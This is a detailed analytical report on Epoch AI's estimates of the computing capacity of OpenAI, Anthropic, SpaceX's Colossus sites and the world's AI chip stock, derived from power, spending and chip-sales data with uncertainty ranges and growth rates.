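Epoch AI assigns a 90% probability that the reported power figures refer to IT power and 10% that they refer to facility power, in which case it divides them by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7. It favors IT power because the technology industry usually quotes that figure, and because assuming facility power gives just over 1 million H100e for the end of 2025, which it considers surprisingly low. The 10% chance of facility power barely changes the central estimate but lowers the bottom of the interval. Modeled IT power for the end of 2025 has a median of 1,950 MW and a range of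 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

OpenAI may have added up its capacity incorrectly, apart from any error due to rounding or definitions. Epoch AI allows for true power between 0.90 and 1.20 times the stated figure, with a median of 1.04.

The estimated deployment lag, the time between Nvidia selling a chip and OpenAI starting to use it, ranges from 0.5 to 2 quarters, with a median of about one. With a lag of one quarter, the chips that OpenAI began using in 2025 are those that Nvidia sold from October 2024 to September 2025. With a lag of two quarters, they are the chips sold from July 2024 to June 2025, when Hopper made up much more of Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI finds that this uncertainty alone can change the estimate of the fleet's efficiency by a factor of 0.83 to 1.16, which would put computing capacity between 1.44 and 2.02 million H100e.

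OpenAI's power would support 1.98 million H100e at a server overhead of 1.00, the low end of Epoch AI's range, and 1.47 million at 1.35, the high end.

Epoch AI has no separate input for the possibility that OpenAI's chip mix differed from the mix in Nvidia's worldwide sales, and there are reasons to think it did. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports, from audited accounts that the *Financial Times* verified, that OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion in 2025. Because so much of OpenAI's budget went to Microsoft, Microsoft's purchases may be a better guide to OpenAI's chips than Nvidia's total sales. Friar wrote that OpenAI trains its most advanced models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure, so it may have sought both new and old chips.

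Blackwell's share of the power added in 2025 has a moderate effect on the estimate. If the share were only 50%, the fleet would have 1.62 million H100e at the end of the year. At 85%, it would have 1.86 million. Both totals fall within the range already implied by the deployment lag.

### Errors in the level and errors in growth

An error that multiplies every year's figure by the same number does not change the growth factor, and neither does a constant PUE. If OpenAI stated facility power in all three years and its PUE was always 1.4, its computing capacity would be 274,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.24 million at the end of 2025. Both figures are 29% below Epoch AI's estimates, but the growth factor is still 4.5.

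| Input | Range | Effect on the end-2025 level | Effect on growth during 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | ±50 MW each year | ±3% | Power growth of 2.8 to 3.5 |
| Facility power instead of IT power | PUE of 1.1 to 1.7 | −9% to −41% | None if the definition and PUE stay the same |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's total | 0.90 to 1.20 | −13% to +15% | None if the error is the same every year |
| Deployment lag | 0.5 to 2 quarters | −17% to +16% | Much of it remains |
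| Server overhead | 1.00 to 1.35 | +14% to −16% | None if it is the same for all chips |

Calculating a range for growth from the intervals for the two levels would therefore be a mistake. Dividing the lowest value for 2025 by the highest for 2024 gives 2.6-fold growth, and dividing the highest for 2025 by the lowest for 2024 gives 7.9-fold growth. Those extremes would require the shared errors to be in opposite directions in the two years.

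Server overhead cancels out of the growth estimate only if it is the same for old and new servers, and it may be higher for the older eight-GPU servers. With an overhead of 1.25 for the A100 and H100 and 1.14 for Blackwell, OpenAI's estimated computing capacity would be lower in both 2024 and 2025. The reduction would be larger for 2024 because that year's fleet consisted almost entirely of the older servers. Estimated growth in 2025 would therefore rise from 4.5-fold to about 4.8-fold.

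The deployment lag doesn't cancel well either. A longer lag removes Blackwell chips from the 2025 fleet, but the 2024 fleet had almost none to remove. If the 2024 figure stayed at 384,000 H100e, the range of lags alone would put growth in 2025 anywhere from 3.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

Rounding has little effect on the latest level, but it accounts for most of the uncertainty about growth in 2024. OpenAI's rounded figure of 0.2 GW could represent anything from 150 to 250 MW, and its 0.6 GW anything from 550 to 650 MW. Power could therefore have grown between 2.2-fold (550 ÷ 250) and 4.3-fold (650 ÷ 150). At the efficiencies in the earlier table, computing capacity would have grown between 2.6-fold and 5.5-fold.

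Power growth would reach those limits only if both figures were off by the full 50 MW in opposite directions. If small rounding errors are more likely than large ones, as Epoch AI assumes, there is about a 90% chance that power capacity grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3.6 in 2024. For 2025 the same calculation gives a narrower range, 3.0 to 3.4, because 50 MW is a much smaller share of 600 MW than of 200 MW. OpenAI's statement that it tripled its capacity is therefore fairly precise for 2025 but only approximate for 2024.

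### Checking the result against spending

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from its reported spending on cloud computing, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are totals for whole years, and the size of the fleet on December 31 depends on how fast OpenAI was spending on that date. Epoch AI therefore interpolates a yearly spending rate for each year-end and converts it with the price of renting chips:

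H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

If spending grew at a steady exponential rate, it reached about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central results then correspond to prices of about $2.30 and $1.70 per H100e-hour.

| | Power model (90% interval) | Spending model (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 H100e (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 H100e (297,000–773,000) |
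| End of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e (1.24–2.17 million) | 1.64 million H100e (1.14–2.41 million) |
| Growth in 2025 | 4.5-fold | 3.2-fold |

The two models give similar totals for the end of 2025. This is good evidence that OpenAI had well over a million H100e, though the models aren't fully independent. In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI gave agreement with the spending estimate as one reason for reading OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power. If it had chosen facility power, its estimate would have been up to about 30% smaller and would have matched the spending estimate less well.

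The models give different growth estimates because they start from different levels. In the spending model, a 2.4-fold rise in spending multiplied by a 1.35-fold improvement in price-performance gives 3.2-fold growth.

Epoch AI relies on the power model because OpenAI disclosed its year-end power directly, whereas the spending model needs extra assumptions to convert yearly totals to year-end rates. The spending model's 2024 estimate of 506,000 H100e is also probably too high, unless OpenAI had substantially more power than it stated. Fitting that much computing capacity into 600 MW would take 843 H100e per MW, and even a fleet made up entirely of H100s provides only 688. The estimate would just fit, under a limit of about 510,000 H100e, if the stated power had been rounded down from 650 MW, there was no power overhead outside the servers, and no A100s remained in the fleet.

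Rental prices could explain the gap. One-year rentals of H100s cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and fell to the low $2s during 2024, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI was still paying around $3 under older contracts, spending $10.2 billion a year would have rented about 388,000 H100e, almost exactly the power model's figure.

The spending figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI based its 2024 total on press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. Assuming three years would raise the 2024 total from $6.8 billion to $7.8 billion. The reports drew on investor documents from September 2024, so their figures included projections for the last quarter.

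The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* reports a later figure from Zitron of $3.77 billion for inference in 2024, twice the earlier one. If the total for 2025 stayed the same, the spending model's estimate for the end of 2024 would rise with this figure to about 580,000 H100e, even further above what 600 MW could power. But according to audited accounts that Zitron later reported, OpenAI's entire cost of revenue that year was $2.65 billion. OpenAI may have booked part of its inference spending under other headings, such as research.

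OpenAI's $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft for 2025 exceeds Epoch AI's figure of $16.3 billion for all cloud providers, even though OpenAI also rented chips elsewhere. Some of the Microsoft total may not be for computing, since OpenAI also gives Microsoft a share of its revenue. Still, the accounts support similar growth in spending. Research and development plus cost of revenue rose by a factor of 2.55, from $10.5 billion to $26.7 billion. With the same improvement in price-performance, computing capacity would have grown 3.4-fold. Both categories include salaries and other costs, so this is only a rough check.

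A more recent estimate is closer to the power model. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth of OpenAI's spending on computing at threefold a year. This implies about fourfold annual growth in capacity, assuming the same rate of improvement in price-performance, but the spending estimate isn't specific to 2025.

### Is fourfold growth right?

OpenAI's computing fleet grew about fourfold a year on average from 2023 to 2025. It went from 103,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents, a factor of 17, or 4.1 a year. Using the spending model's final value of 1.64 million instead gives 4.0 a year. The disputed figure for the end of 2024 doesn't affect this average, which depends only on the first and last values.

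The disputed figure for the end of 2024 determines whether growth sped up or slowed down. If OpenAI had 384,000 H100e then, its computing capacity grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025. If it had 506,000, capacity grew 4.9-fold and then 3.2-fold. The physical limit on a 600 MW fleet favors the lower figure, but the evidence doesn't establish that growth accelerated. The evidence also doesn't fully support Epoch AI's statement in September that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both years. Epoch AI's May article had rounded the three levels to 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million, which makes growth look more even than it does in the later estimates.

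The average also depends on the 0.2 GW figure for 2023, which is a weak point because Epoch AI gives no spending estimate for that year to check it against. Rounding alone could put average growth in computing capacity anywhere from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold a year. If rounding and the deployment lag are treated as unrelated errors that need not both take their extreme values, the combined range is about 3.7-fold to 4.6-fold.

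### What the count leaves out

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for products such as Copilot and the Azure API, which lets other companies build the models into their software. Epoch AI thinks the gigawatt figures for OpenAI probably exclude these chips. In May it estimated that including them would add around 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%. By September it was treating 25% as a high estimate. An extra 25% would be about 435,000 H100e at the end of 2025, for a total of 2.18 million. If the 1.9 GW already includes Microsoft chips equal to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, that fleet was about 1.39 million H100e.

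Whether to count these chips depends on the purpose of the count. They earned revenue for OpenAI, as its own inference did, but OpenAI received only about 20% of the sales and couldn't reassign the chips to research. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, it has received no share of the sales. It is better to leave the chips out when measuring the computing that OpenAI controls.

Leaving out Microsoft's chips distorts the growth estimate only if their size relative to OpenAI's fleet changed. If they equaled 10% of the fleet in 2024 and 25% in 2025, the combined capacity grew 5.1-fold in 2025. If the ratio instead fell from 25% to 10%, the combined capacity grew 4.0-fold.

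The count also covers all the capacity available to OpenAI, including idle chips, and doesn't separate research from serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025. Research and development accounted for 74% of the spending in the 2024 figures. If the year-end fleets were divided in the same proportions, capacity grew about 3.1-fold for research and development and about 8.6-fold for inference in 2025. With the higher leaked figure for inference in 2024, growth would be about 4.0-fold for research and development and 5.3-fold for inference.

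## Anthropic's mixed fleet and SpaceX's counted chips

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly two thirds of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI could convert OpenAI's power capacity into H100e using Nvidia's sales mix, but Anthropic also rents many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and Google's TPUs, so its average efficiency depends on which suppliers it uses as well as how new the chips are. SpaceX has stated how many chips it has at its two Colossus sites, so those counts are useful for checking the conversion between power and chips.

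### From 1.4 GW to 1.19 million H100e

Anthropic's power figure comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which estimated in its memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a motive to put the figure low. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the same figure, but it may also come from the memo. Epoch AI uses a median of 1,377 MW, with a 90% interval of about 1.0 to 1.9 GW. The low end of that interval covers most of the risk that OpenAI meant facility power.

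The next step is to estimate the efficiency of each kind of chip.

| Chips | IT watts per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 871 | 0.656 | 754 |
| Nvidia, 1.48 Hopper GPUs per Blackwell GPU | 1,710 | 1.62 | 945 |
| Google TPUs, fifth generation on | – | – | 1,009 |

Trainium2 is slightly more efficient than the H100 and much less efficient than Blackwell. Its wattage is an estimate, so its true efficiency could be about 15% lower or 20% higher. To get the TPU figure, Epoch AI multiplies each TPU's rated power by 1.742, the ratio of IT power to chip power in an Nvidia GB200 rack. The TPU figure also covers Google's whole fleet, and Anthropic may rent a newer or older selection. Because the Nvidia and TPU figures are so close, Epoch AI treats these chips as one group at the midpoint, 977 H100e per MW.

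If Trainium2 accounts for half of the 1.4 GW, the calculation is:

Trainium2: 700 MW × 754 = 528,000 H100e

Nvidia and TPU: 700 MW × 977 = 684,000 H100e

The total is 1.21 million H100e. Epoch AI gets 1.19 million because it uses slightly different median inputs, 1,377 MW of power and a 52% Trainium2 share. Its 90% interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million, and the fleet average is 865 H100e per MW.

The estimate of Trainium2's share of Anthropic's power is based mainly on Project Rainier, Amazon's program of data centers for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the project's Indiana campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. At 871 W each, they would need 610 MW, or 44% of Anthropic's power. Amazon also has a Mississippi site with about 200,000 H100e, and at least one analyst assigns that site to Anthropic. If Anthropic used all of it, Trainium2's share would rise to about 64%.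 Amazon's total supply is consistent with either figure, since Amazon said it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would draw 1.2 GW.

Unlike Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, this one includes the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run Claude for their own cloud customers, because Anthropic pays for them. Epoch AI estimates that these customers accounted for 20–25% of Anthropic's inference revenue in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, $4.1 billion of Anthropic's reported $6.8 billion in cloud computing spending that year went to training. If the rest went to inference, and these customers' share of inference computing matched their share of revenue, serving them took 8–10% of Anthropic's capacity. Excluding those chips would reduce Anthropic's total to about 1.08 million H100e.

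### Efficiency can change without better chips

The estimate isn't very sensitive to the chip mix. When Epoch AI raises the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80%, the total falls 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. Uncertainty about power matters far more. At the same average efficiency, the low and high ends of the power range give 0.86 million and 1.63 million H100e.

A change in the mix over time has a larger effect on growth. If a developer triples its power while moving from 20% Trainium2 to 80%, its average efficiency falls from 932 to 799 H100e per MW, and its computing capacity grows only 2.6-fold. A developer that triples its power while moving from 80% to 20% gets 3.5-fold growth and an apparent efficiency gain of 17%. Both developers bought the same kinds of chips throughout, so the change in efficiency comes entirely from purchasing choices. Dividing growth in computing by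 growth in power therefore doesn't isolate technical progress for a mixed fleet.

A less efficient chip can still be a sensible purchase if it is cheap. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's Trainium and TPU chips may cost it less than Nvidia's. How a company weighs price-performance against H100e per MW will depend on whether it is shorter of money or power.

Amazon's newer chip could reverse Trainium's efficiency disadvantage. Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) reports that Amazon promises a fourfold gain in energy efficiency for its Trainium3 servers. Trainium2 provides 754 H100e per MW, so a fourfold gain would give about 3,000, more than Nvidia's Rubin. But Amazon may have been comparing performance on real workloads, so a reliable H100e calculation requires the chip's rated speed and power.

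### Why 5.7-fold growth is doubtful

Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic's computing capacity grew 5.7-fold in 2025, from 209,000 H100e to 1.19 million. Epoch AI had no power figure for the end of 2024, so it started from reported cloud spending of $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. It estimated a spending rate of $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024 and a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour:

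$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) = 209,000 H100e

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. The growth factor divides an estimate based on power by one based on spending. The main errors in the two years are unrelated, so they don't cancel out as they do in OpenAI's case. Treating these errors as independent gives a 90% interval for growth of about 3.4-fold to 9.5-fold.

Yearly spending grew only 2.7-fold, but capacity could still have grown 5.7-fold, because spending may have risen late in the year and prices fell. Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 and its November amendment are more recent than Epoch AI's model and can be used to test these explanations. The table combines figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) and Sacra's *Anthropic*.

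| Period | Compute and infrastructure expense | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.05 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about $2.4 billion | $9.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.3 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $22.4 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.86 billion | $39.5 billion |

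The fourth-quarter figure is the least certain. It is the press-reported $6.8 billion minus the filing's nine-month total, and the two sources may define spending differently.

Based on the rates on either side of New Year, Anthropic was spending about $11.4 billion a year on compute at the end of 2025, 3.2 times the rate Epoch AI gives for a year earlier. For capacity to have grown 5.7-fold, Anthropic's price per H100e-hour must have fallen by 44%, from $1.95 to $1.09. In Epoch AI's spending model for OpenAI, the price fell by only 26% that year. With a 26% fall, Anthropic would have had about 900,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and its capacity would have grown 4.3-fold.

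A price of $1.09 is low but possible. Epoch AI thinks Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 for Nvidia chips under long contracts in late 2025, and Anthropic's other chips are probably cheaper. However, 900,000 H100e would need about 1,040 MW of IT power, which 1.4 GW of facility power would supply at a PUE of 1.35.

A comparison with OpenAI raises the same problem. The memo puts Anthropic's power at 74% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Late growth at Anthropic, a possibility Epoch AI suggests, would explain little of the gap, because Anthropic's spending rate was still only about 47% of OpenAI's at the end of the year. Trainium2's lower efficiency also explains little, since Anthropic's fleet average was only about 3% below OpenAI's. The remaining possible explanations are cheaper chips, accounting differences and an error in the memo.

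Most of this evidence fits four- to sixfold growth. In May, Epoch AI wrote that Anthropic was probably growing faster than OpenAI, whose capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. That remains plausible, but the figures are too uncertain to confirm it.

### Spending and contracts in 2026

Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.8 times that of a year earlier. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds fourfold annual growth over a longer period, starting from $433 million in 2023.

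Spending growth in 2026 overstates capacity growth because computing prices are higher. According to Sacra, Anthropic attributed its lower third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing, about half of the quarter's bill. Its deal with SpaceX gives an idea of the prices. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026). Epoch AI reports that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 SpaceX GPUs. If those are Blackwell GPUs, Google's price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, Anthropic's monthly payment would cover about 380,000 H100e.

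Dividing Anthropic's whole third-quarter bill by $1.09 an hour gives an estimate of 4.1 million H100e. If $3.75 billion of the bill paid for 380,000 H100e from SpaceX, the estimated total falls to 2.9 million. Other expensive short-term capacity would lower it further.

The filing's figures for future capacity are also hard to convert because they are in dollars. Forlini reports $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion that start between 2028 and 2031. By the November amendment, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totaled $895.4 billion, according to Sacra, with $69.8 billion due in the year after September 2026. If all $69.8 billion went to renting chips, it would pay for 7.3 million H100e for a year at $1.09 an hour each, or 1.8 million at $4.50.

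Anthropic now spreads its work across Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips, so its mix can keep shifting. Some of its power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic could therefore replace the chips at a site several times, raising its computing capacity without adding power capacity.

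### Colossus as a check

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired the AI developer xAI, now called SpaceXAI. It owns the two Colossus sites near Memphis. Epoch AI takes most of its chip counts for SpaceX from company statements, which is less error-prone than inferring the mix of chips. Multiplying these counts by the IT watts per chip from the Nvidia comparison predicts how much power the sites need.

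| Site and phase | Chips | Running by | H100e | Predicted IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 200,000 Hopper, 30,000 Blackwell | End of 2025 | 276,000 | 353 MW |
| Colossus 2, phase 1 | 110,000 GB200 | October 2025 | 278,000 | 230 MW |
| Colossus 2, phase 2 | 110,000 GB300 | April 2026 | 278,000 | 244 MW |
| Total | 450,000 | | 832,000 | 827 MW |

SpaceX reported a nameplate (rated maximum) capacity of 1.0 GW for March 31, 2026, which is 21% above the prediction. Because the reported figure is rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, the gap could be anywhere from 15% to 27%.

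If SpaceX's figure is facility power, a PUE of about 1.21 would explain the gap. That is close to Epoch AI's default for the largest cloud companies. But SpaceX calls the figure "compute power", which suggests IT power. In that case, equipment outside the servers would have to add about 38% to server power, slightly more than the top of Epoch AI's range. Allowing for rounding, 31% would be enough.

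SpaceX may also have had more chips than the table includes. The missing 173 MW could power about 78,000 GB300s. Epoch AI estimated in September that the two sites had reached 1.4 million H100e, so SpaceX may have installed some of the later chips by March.

The nameplate figure almost certainly includes phase 2. Without it, the predicted IT power is only 583 MW, and 1.0 GW would imply a PUE of 1.71, far too high for a new site. Some phase 2 chips may still not have been running on March 31, since nameplate capacity can include equipment that is installed but not yet in use. Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images suggested that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 GPUs in January.

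Treating SpaceX's 1.0 GW as IT power would have given about 1.01 million H100e instead of the counted 832,000. The simplest explanation seems to be that the 1.0 GW is facility power, though the evidence doesn't settle it. This matters for OpenAI and Anthropic because their gigawatt figures also aren't labeled as IT or facility power. If those figures overstate IT power by the same proportion, OpenAI had 1.44 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had 0.98 million. Both totals are within Epoch AI's intervals.

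The chip counts also give a growth rate that doesn't depend on any company's gigawatt figure. Colossus's computing capacity grew 3.3-fold in a year, from about 167,000 H100e at the end of 2024, all from Hopper chips, to 554,000. Predicted IT power grew 2.4-fold, from 243 to 583 MW, and efficiency rose by 38% as SpaceX added Blackwell chips. The main uncertainty is how much of Colossus 1's second half was running at the end of 2024. Depending on that share, capacity grew between 2.8-fold and 4.0-fold. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's total, including rented chips and smaller sites, grew 3.1-fold, from 203,000 to 635,000 H100e.

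In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has mostly Hopper chips and averages about 780 H100e per MW. The deal added no chips to the world's supply, but it changed both companies' efficiency figures. For the phases in the table, removing Colossus 1 raises SpaceXAI's average from 1,006 to about 1,170 H100e per MW. Adding it to Anthropic's end-2025 fleet lowers Anthropic's average from 865 to about 847.

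## The world's AI chips, counted from sales

Nobody publishes a power figure for all the world's AI chips, so a global estimate has to start from chip sales. Epoch AI counts the chips that companies have sold, converts them directly into H100e, and then works out how much power they need. By its count, companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and running all of those chips at once would take about 30 GW. Recent growth splits much as it did for OpenAI, with more power providing roughly three quarters to four fifths of it and better chips the rest. But a fifth or more of the 20 million may not have been running yet.

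### From revenue to chips

Chip makers rarely say how many AI chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides revenue by an estimated price. In the quarter to January 2025, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell chips, at roughly $37,000 per GPU:

$11 billion ÷ $37,000 = 297,000 GPUs

297,000 × 2.53 H100e = 752,000 H100e

297,000 × 1,200 W × 2.5 = 0.89 GW

The 1,200 W is the rated power of the GPU alone, and the factor of 2.5 covers everything else on the site. Two of that quarter's three months fell in 2024, so Epoch AI assigns two thirds of these GPUs, about 201,000, to 2024.

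The price is the weakest input. Nvidia's chief executive has said the company shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell. In H100e, Nvidia's counts come to 11.6 million and the model's to 10.7 million, so the model is about 8% low. Part of the gap may come from a coding error recorded in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, in which the code used higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended and so lowered the estimated number of chips.

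Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom at an undisclosed price, so Epoch AI estimates what a TPU costs Broadcom to produce and adds Broadcom's profit margin. At the central estimate of a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.60), or $2,500. Plausible margins of 50% to 65% would put the price between $2,000 and $2,860. For the same spending, Google could therefore have bought up to 25% more chips than the central estimate, or up to 13% fewer.

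The largest known error was in the estimate of Amazon's chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated from data center evidence that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon then said it had 1.4 million. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, or nearly 4% of the world total.

The count also leaves out smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras, and the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. According to Epoch AI, most of its intervals for one chip type in one quarter span a factor of about two. Errors for different chips partly cancel in the total, but an error in Nvidia's prices would not cancel, because Nvidia supplies over 60% of the computing capacity.

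### From chip watts to site watts

Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of AI sites by multiplying the rated power of every chip sold by 2.5. It rounded this figure up from 2.44, the total multiplier in its breakdown of a GB200 site. In that breakdown, GPUs take about 40% of the site's power, the rest of the server 22%, switches and other IT equipment 9%, and cooling and conversion losses 29%. At those shares, the world's 30 GW would include about 12 GW for the chips, 9 GW for the rest of the servers and other IT equipment, and 9 GW for cooling and losses.

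Applying one multiplier to every chip creates two errors, one that overstates total power and one that understates it. The PUE of 1.40 is an average of two estimates, 1.44 for data centers above 30 MW and 1.35 for AI data centers with Nvidia chips. The largest cloud companies own many of the world's chips, and Epoch AI's default for their sites is 1.2. If every data center had a PUE of 1.2, the total would fall from 30 GW to about 26 GW. In older servers, parts other than the GPUs use a larger share of the power. A whole server draws 1.82 times the power of its GPUs for the H100 and 2.03 times for the A100, compared with 1.53 for the GB200. Using the right ratio for each of these chips would raise the total by about 7%.

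### Power and efficiency in the global total

The sales data list both H100e and rated watts for nearly every chip, so they show how much of the growth in the world's AI computing came from chip efficiency. The table adds up Epoch AI's January 2026 data for all chips sold since the start of 2022. It stops in September 2025 because the data for the last quarter of that year were incomplete.

| | Sold by September 2024 | Sold by September 2025 | Growth factor |
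|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (million H100e) | 4.98 | 16.54 | 3.32 |
| Rated power of the chips alone (GW) | 4.11 | 10.90 | 2.65 |
| Efficiency (H100e per MW of chip power) | 1,211 | 1,517 | 1.25 |

Power capacity grew 2.65-fold, and average efficiency rose 25%. The chips sold during the year were about 41% more efficient than the earlier ones, but the earlier chips still accounted for 38% of the power in September 2025.

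The 25% efficiency gain is probably too low, because it leaves out the server around the chip. With the server ratios above, power grew only 2.5-fold and efficiency rose by 33%, the same as OpenAI's average from 2023 to 2025. Power then accounts for 76% instead of 81% of the growth in logarithmic terms. Correcting the Trainium2 count changes the efficiency gain by only about one percentage point.

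The corrected data give a world average of roughly 820 H100e per MW of IT power in September 2025. OpenAI's fleet had about 890 per MW at the end of the year. One reason for the difference is that the world total includes chips OpenAI doesn't use, such as the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules for China. The H20 has the same rated power as an A100 but less than half its computing capacity. Leaving it out would raise the world average by about 4%.

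Based on the table, 30 GW also seems a little low for the end of 2025. At 2.5 times chip power, the chips sold by September needed 27 GW, and companies were buying another 5 GW worth each quarter. Even after the Trainium2 correction, the total for December would be about 31 GW.

### More chips, or more powerful ones

A count of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity because the capacity of each chip can change. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, while their total computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100e. Capacity per chip therefore rose by 21% (2 ÷ 1.65 = 1.21), from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100e. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, name this doubling as one contributor to the recent growth of the world's computing capacity.

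The average rose because Broadcom shipped a different mix of chips. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company delivered the TPUv7 in high volume and began production shipments of its successor, the TPUv8i (Constellation Research, *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*).

A chip can have more computing capacity without being more efficient. In Epoch AI's data, a TPUv7 has 2.5 times the computing capacity of the TPUv6e before it, but its rated power is also 2.5 times as high, at 960 W compared with 380 W. Both provide about 2,400 H100e per MW of chip power.

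### Growth of sales and growth of the stock

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for the world's AI chips, 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold a year. It describes the first as growth in total computing capacity since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. But it fitted this trend to the H100e sold in each quarter, so 3.3 is a growth rate for sales. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) reports the second rate, finding that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

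Both rates therefore measure sales. They differ because only the 3.3 covers the boom of 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. The 2.5 better describes current growth. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

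Growth in the stock changes more slowly than growth in sales, because the stock includes the chips from all earlier years. The stock tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million to 20 million H100e. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year from then on, the stock will grow 2.7-fold in the first year and 2.6-fold in the second.

Growth in earlier years is harder to measure because the coverage changed. The counted stock grew 4.4-fold in 2024, but the data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from that year on. The stock of Nvidia and Google chips alone grew 3.6-fold. Epoch AI puts the other three companies at under 10% of production in early 2024, but in its table they supply about 25% of the computing capacity sold that quarter, partly because the Trainium2 count is inflated. Including them has less effect on the long-run sales trend. From the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, sales grew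 3.4-fold a year with these companies and 3.2-fold without them.

### Chips sold but not yet running

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom record a sale when they deliver the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers. The finished servers must then reach a data center, where technicians install them. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips running from total sales at an earlier date. With a lag of one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. With a lag of two quarters, they were those sold by the end of June, about 12 million. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would be 11% of the world's running capacity in the first case and 15% in the second.

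A few months matter this much only because the stock is growing so fast:

share running = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(lag in years)

If the stock of chips triples in a year, 76% of it is running with a lag of one quarter and 58% with a lag of two. If the stock grows 1.5-fold, 90% is running with a lag of one quarter. Epoch AI assumes lags of 0.5 to 2 quarters for both Google and Meta, but its central estimates are that 69% of Google's chips and 74% of Meta's were running at the end of 2025. Google's share is lower because its stock grew 3.7-fold that year and Meta's grew 2.8-fold, so a larger share of Google's chips were new.

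There is little direct evidence on the lag. The best comes from CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months from receiving hardware to earning money from it, and that by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". These times describe a single buyer and start when CoreWeave receives the hardware, so they leave out any wait at the company that assembles the servers.

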